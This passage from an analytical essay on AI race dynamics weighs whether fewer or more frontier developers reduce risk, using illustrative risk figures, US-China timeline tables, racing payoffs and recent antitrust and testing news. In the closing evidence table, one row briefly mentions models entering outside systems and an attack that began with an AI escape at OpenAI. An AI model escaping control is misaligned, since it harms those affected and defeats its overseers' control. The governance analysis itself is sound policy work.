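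In the principles, OpenAI instead expects periods when it will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is vaguer than the Charter because it doesn't specify what would start such a period or who would have to stop. But it avoids a conflict in the Charter, which also promises to avoid concentrating power. A developer that stops competing and puts its staff and computing behind the leader adds to that concentration. Altman writes that power spread among people is much better than power in the hands of a few companies. In the first row of the example, going from four developers to three lowers total risk by 0.9 percentage points, while going from two to one raises it by four. Stepping aside is therefore most useful in a crowded field and may do harm if only one rival would remain.

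### Foreign rivals

A government can limit the number of developers at home but not abroad. Suppose the first row of the example also includes two foreign developers that each carry a 2 per cent risk and do nothing to stop a seizure of power at home. Total risk rises by three to four percentage points, but it is still lowest with three domestic developers, at 13.2 per cent, compared with 13.3 per cent with two and 14.1 per cent with four.

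A foreign rival is therefore a reason for more or fewer developers at home only if the domestic number changes how the rival behaves or how long a lead the country has over it. If merging all domestic developers into one project frightened the two foreign developers into doubling their risk, total risk would rise from 17.2 to 20.5 per cent.

Forethought finds it unclear how merging the Western projects would affect the race with China. Pooling computing power might speed up the United States and lengthen its lead. This could make the race safer, since a country with a longer lead has more room to slow down at the most dangerous moment. But China might merge its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan, which makes many of the most advanced chips.

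Much depends on the response. Suppose, for example, that the United States is 24 months of work away from a dangerous level of capability, and China is seven months behind, its average lag since 2023.

| What happens | United States arrives after | China arrives after | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 24 months | 31 months | 7 months |
| A merger speeds up the United States by 20% | 20 months | 31 months | 11 months |
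| Both countries merge their projects and speed up by 20% | 20 months | 25.8 months | 5.8 months |
| A merger slows the United States by 10%, and China speeds up by 20% | 26.7 months | 25.8 months | China arrives first |

If each country merges its developers and both speed up, dangerous systems arrive sooner and the leader has less time to make them safe. Even the 11-month lead helps only if the government uses it to work on safety. Forethought doubts it would, because a project created to beat China would find it politically hard to slow down.

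Katzke and Futerman worry that a national project could provoke a war. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military superiority, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it finished. They think this danger can be avoided only if the rival doesn't understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can win the race itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over work that looks harmless, though they think it more likely if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. A single government project would probably look less harmless than several companies selling chatbots.

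If China is already racing, restraint by the United States may gain nothing, but if it isn't, a merger intended to win the race could start one. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. RAND, an American research organisation, describes its model of the choice as neutral between the two sides of the debate, and the results suggest that incentives will keep favouring faster development.

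Whether a country benefits from restraint depends partly on how many foreign rivals it has. *Against racing to AGI* gives illustrative payoffs for two countries. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A country that takes its rival's choice as fixed should therefore race. But the paper argues that racing makes the rival more likely to race, which can make holding back the better choice.

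1. Suppose the rival races 90 per cent of the time if the country races, and 20 per cent of the time if it holds back.
2. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 on average.
3. Holding back is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so it is the better choice.
4. Now add a second rival that behaves in the same way and decides independently, and suppose that one racing rival is as bad as two. Holding back is worth 0.64 × 3 = 1.92, and racing is worth 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 4 = 2.02.

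Adding one more rival makes racing slightly better than restraint. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies more generally, because restraint works only if every rival capable of racing also holds back.

Countries can restrain one another only if they can see what the others are doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI, as a weapons programme differs from a power station. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count. Developments so far support their view, because companies train the strongest models of 2026 in ordinary data centres and sell them as commercial products. Inspectors could more easily watch a few large sites than many small ones, which is an argument for fewer developers in each country.

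A leader might persuade a follower to stay out by sharing technology. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from 2022, finds that when the rewards for leading are high, such a bargain works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. A merger that greatly lengthened the American lead could therefore make a deal impossible. OpenAI has suggested a less ambitious form of cooperation. According to Rai, it called in September 2026 for the United States to lead work on global technical standards for frontier AI. If China accepted them, the number of developers in each country would matter less.

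### The facts that would decide it

Two of the most important open questions are whether developers can slow down together and whether they can check one another. New evidence on both appeared in September 2026, and most of it was discouraging.

Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that Amodei, in his essay, had asked the American government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. Many people suspected that the companies had other motives. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI down. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver, and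 Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

The suit may fail, since executives can publicly agree that something is a good idea without agreeing to do it. But the suit means the legal danger is more than an excuse. A small group of developers is more likely to agree unanimously on a slowdown, but an agreement among three companies that control the whole market looks much more like a cartel.

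An agreement that would have let OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models collapsed after reaching the contract stage, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). This is one report from an investment website, published two days after Rai described the talks as continuing. If it is right, even the two companies most willing to test each other have done so only once.

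| Question | Answer that favours fewer developers | Answer that favours more | Evidence by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each developer add a separate danger? | Yes, mostly | No, they mostly share one | Four companies' models entered outside systems, largely because of one supplier's mistake, but the attack on Hugging Face began with an escape at OpenAI |
| How likely is a sole developer's leadership, or its government, to seize power? | About as likely as one developer is to cause a disaster | Many times as likely | Arguments and historical coups, but no measurements |
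| Does a newcomer make the others hurry? | Yes, and they take fewer precautions | No, or they copy its precautions | The account of ChatGPT's release, and safety policies that depend on rivals; against this, companies paused in 2026 with rivals close behind |
| Is the newcomer more careful than those it replaces? | No, or it replaces nobody | Yes, and it stays careful | Founders' stated intentions, which are weak evidence |
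| Do rivals find each other's hidden faults? | Rarely | Often, and before release | One published exercise, on models already on sale; Ehsan reports that a second fell through |
| Can developers slow down together? | Only if there are few of them | Yes, however many there are, because a law binds them all | Public support from several executives, an antitrust suit, and a White House accord with no limit on speed |
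| Can governments protect and regulate several developers at once? | No, they could manage only one | Yes | Laws in California and the European Union, but large gaps and no record yet of preventing a disaster |
| How would China respond to a Western merger? | It would keep its present pace | It would speed up, steal more or attack | None directly; Rendall and colleagues think China is not yet bent on racing |
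| How quickly would the leader pull away once AI does AI research? | So quickly that rivals couldn't restrain it | Slowly enough for rivals to keep up | The leaders were about two months apart in September 2026, but no company had fully automated its research |

The answers are linked. Someone who trusts governments to regulate several companies well will probably think an extra developer less dangerous, but may also trust a government to control a single project. Confidence in government therefore makes the number of developers matter less, without clearly favouring few or many.
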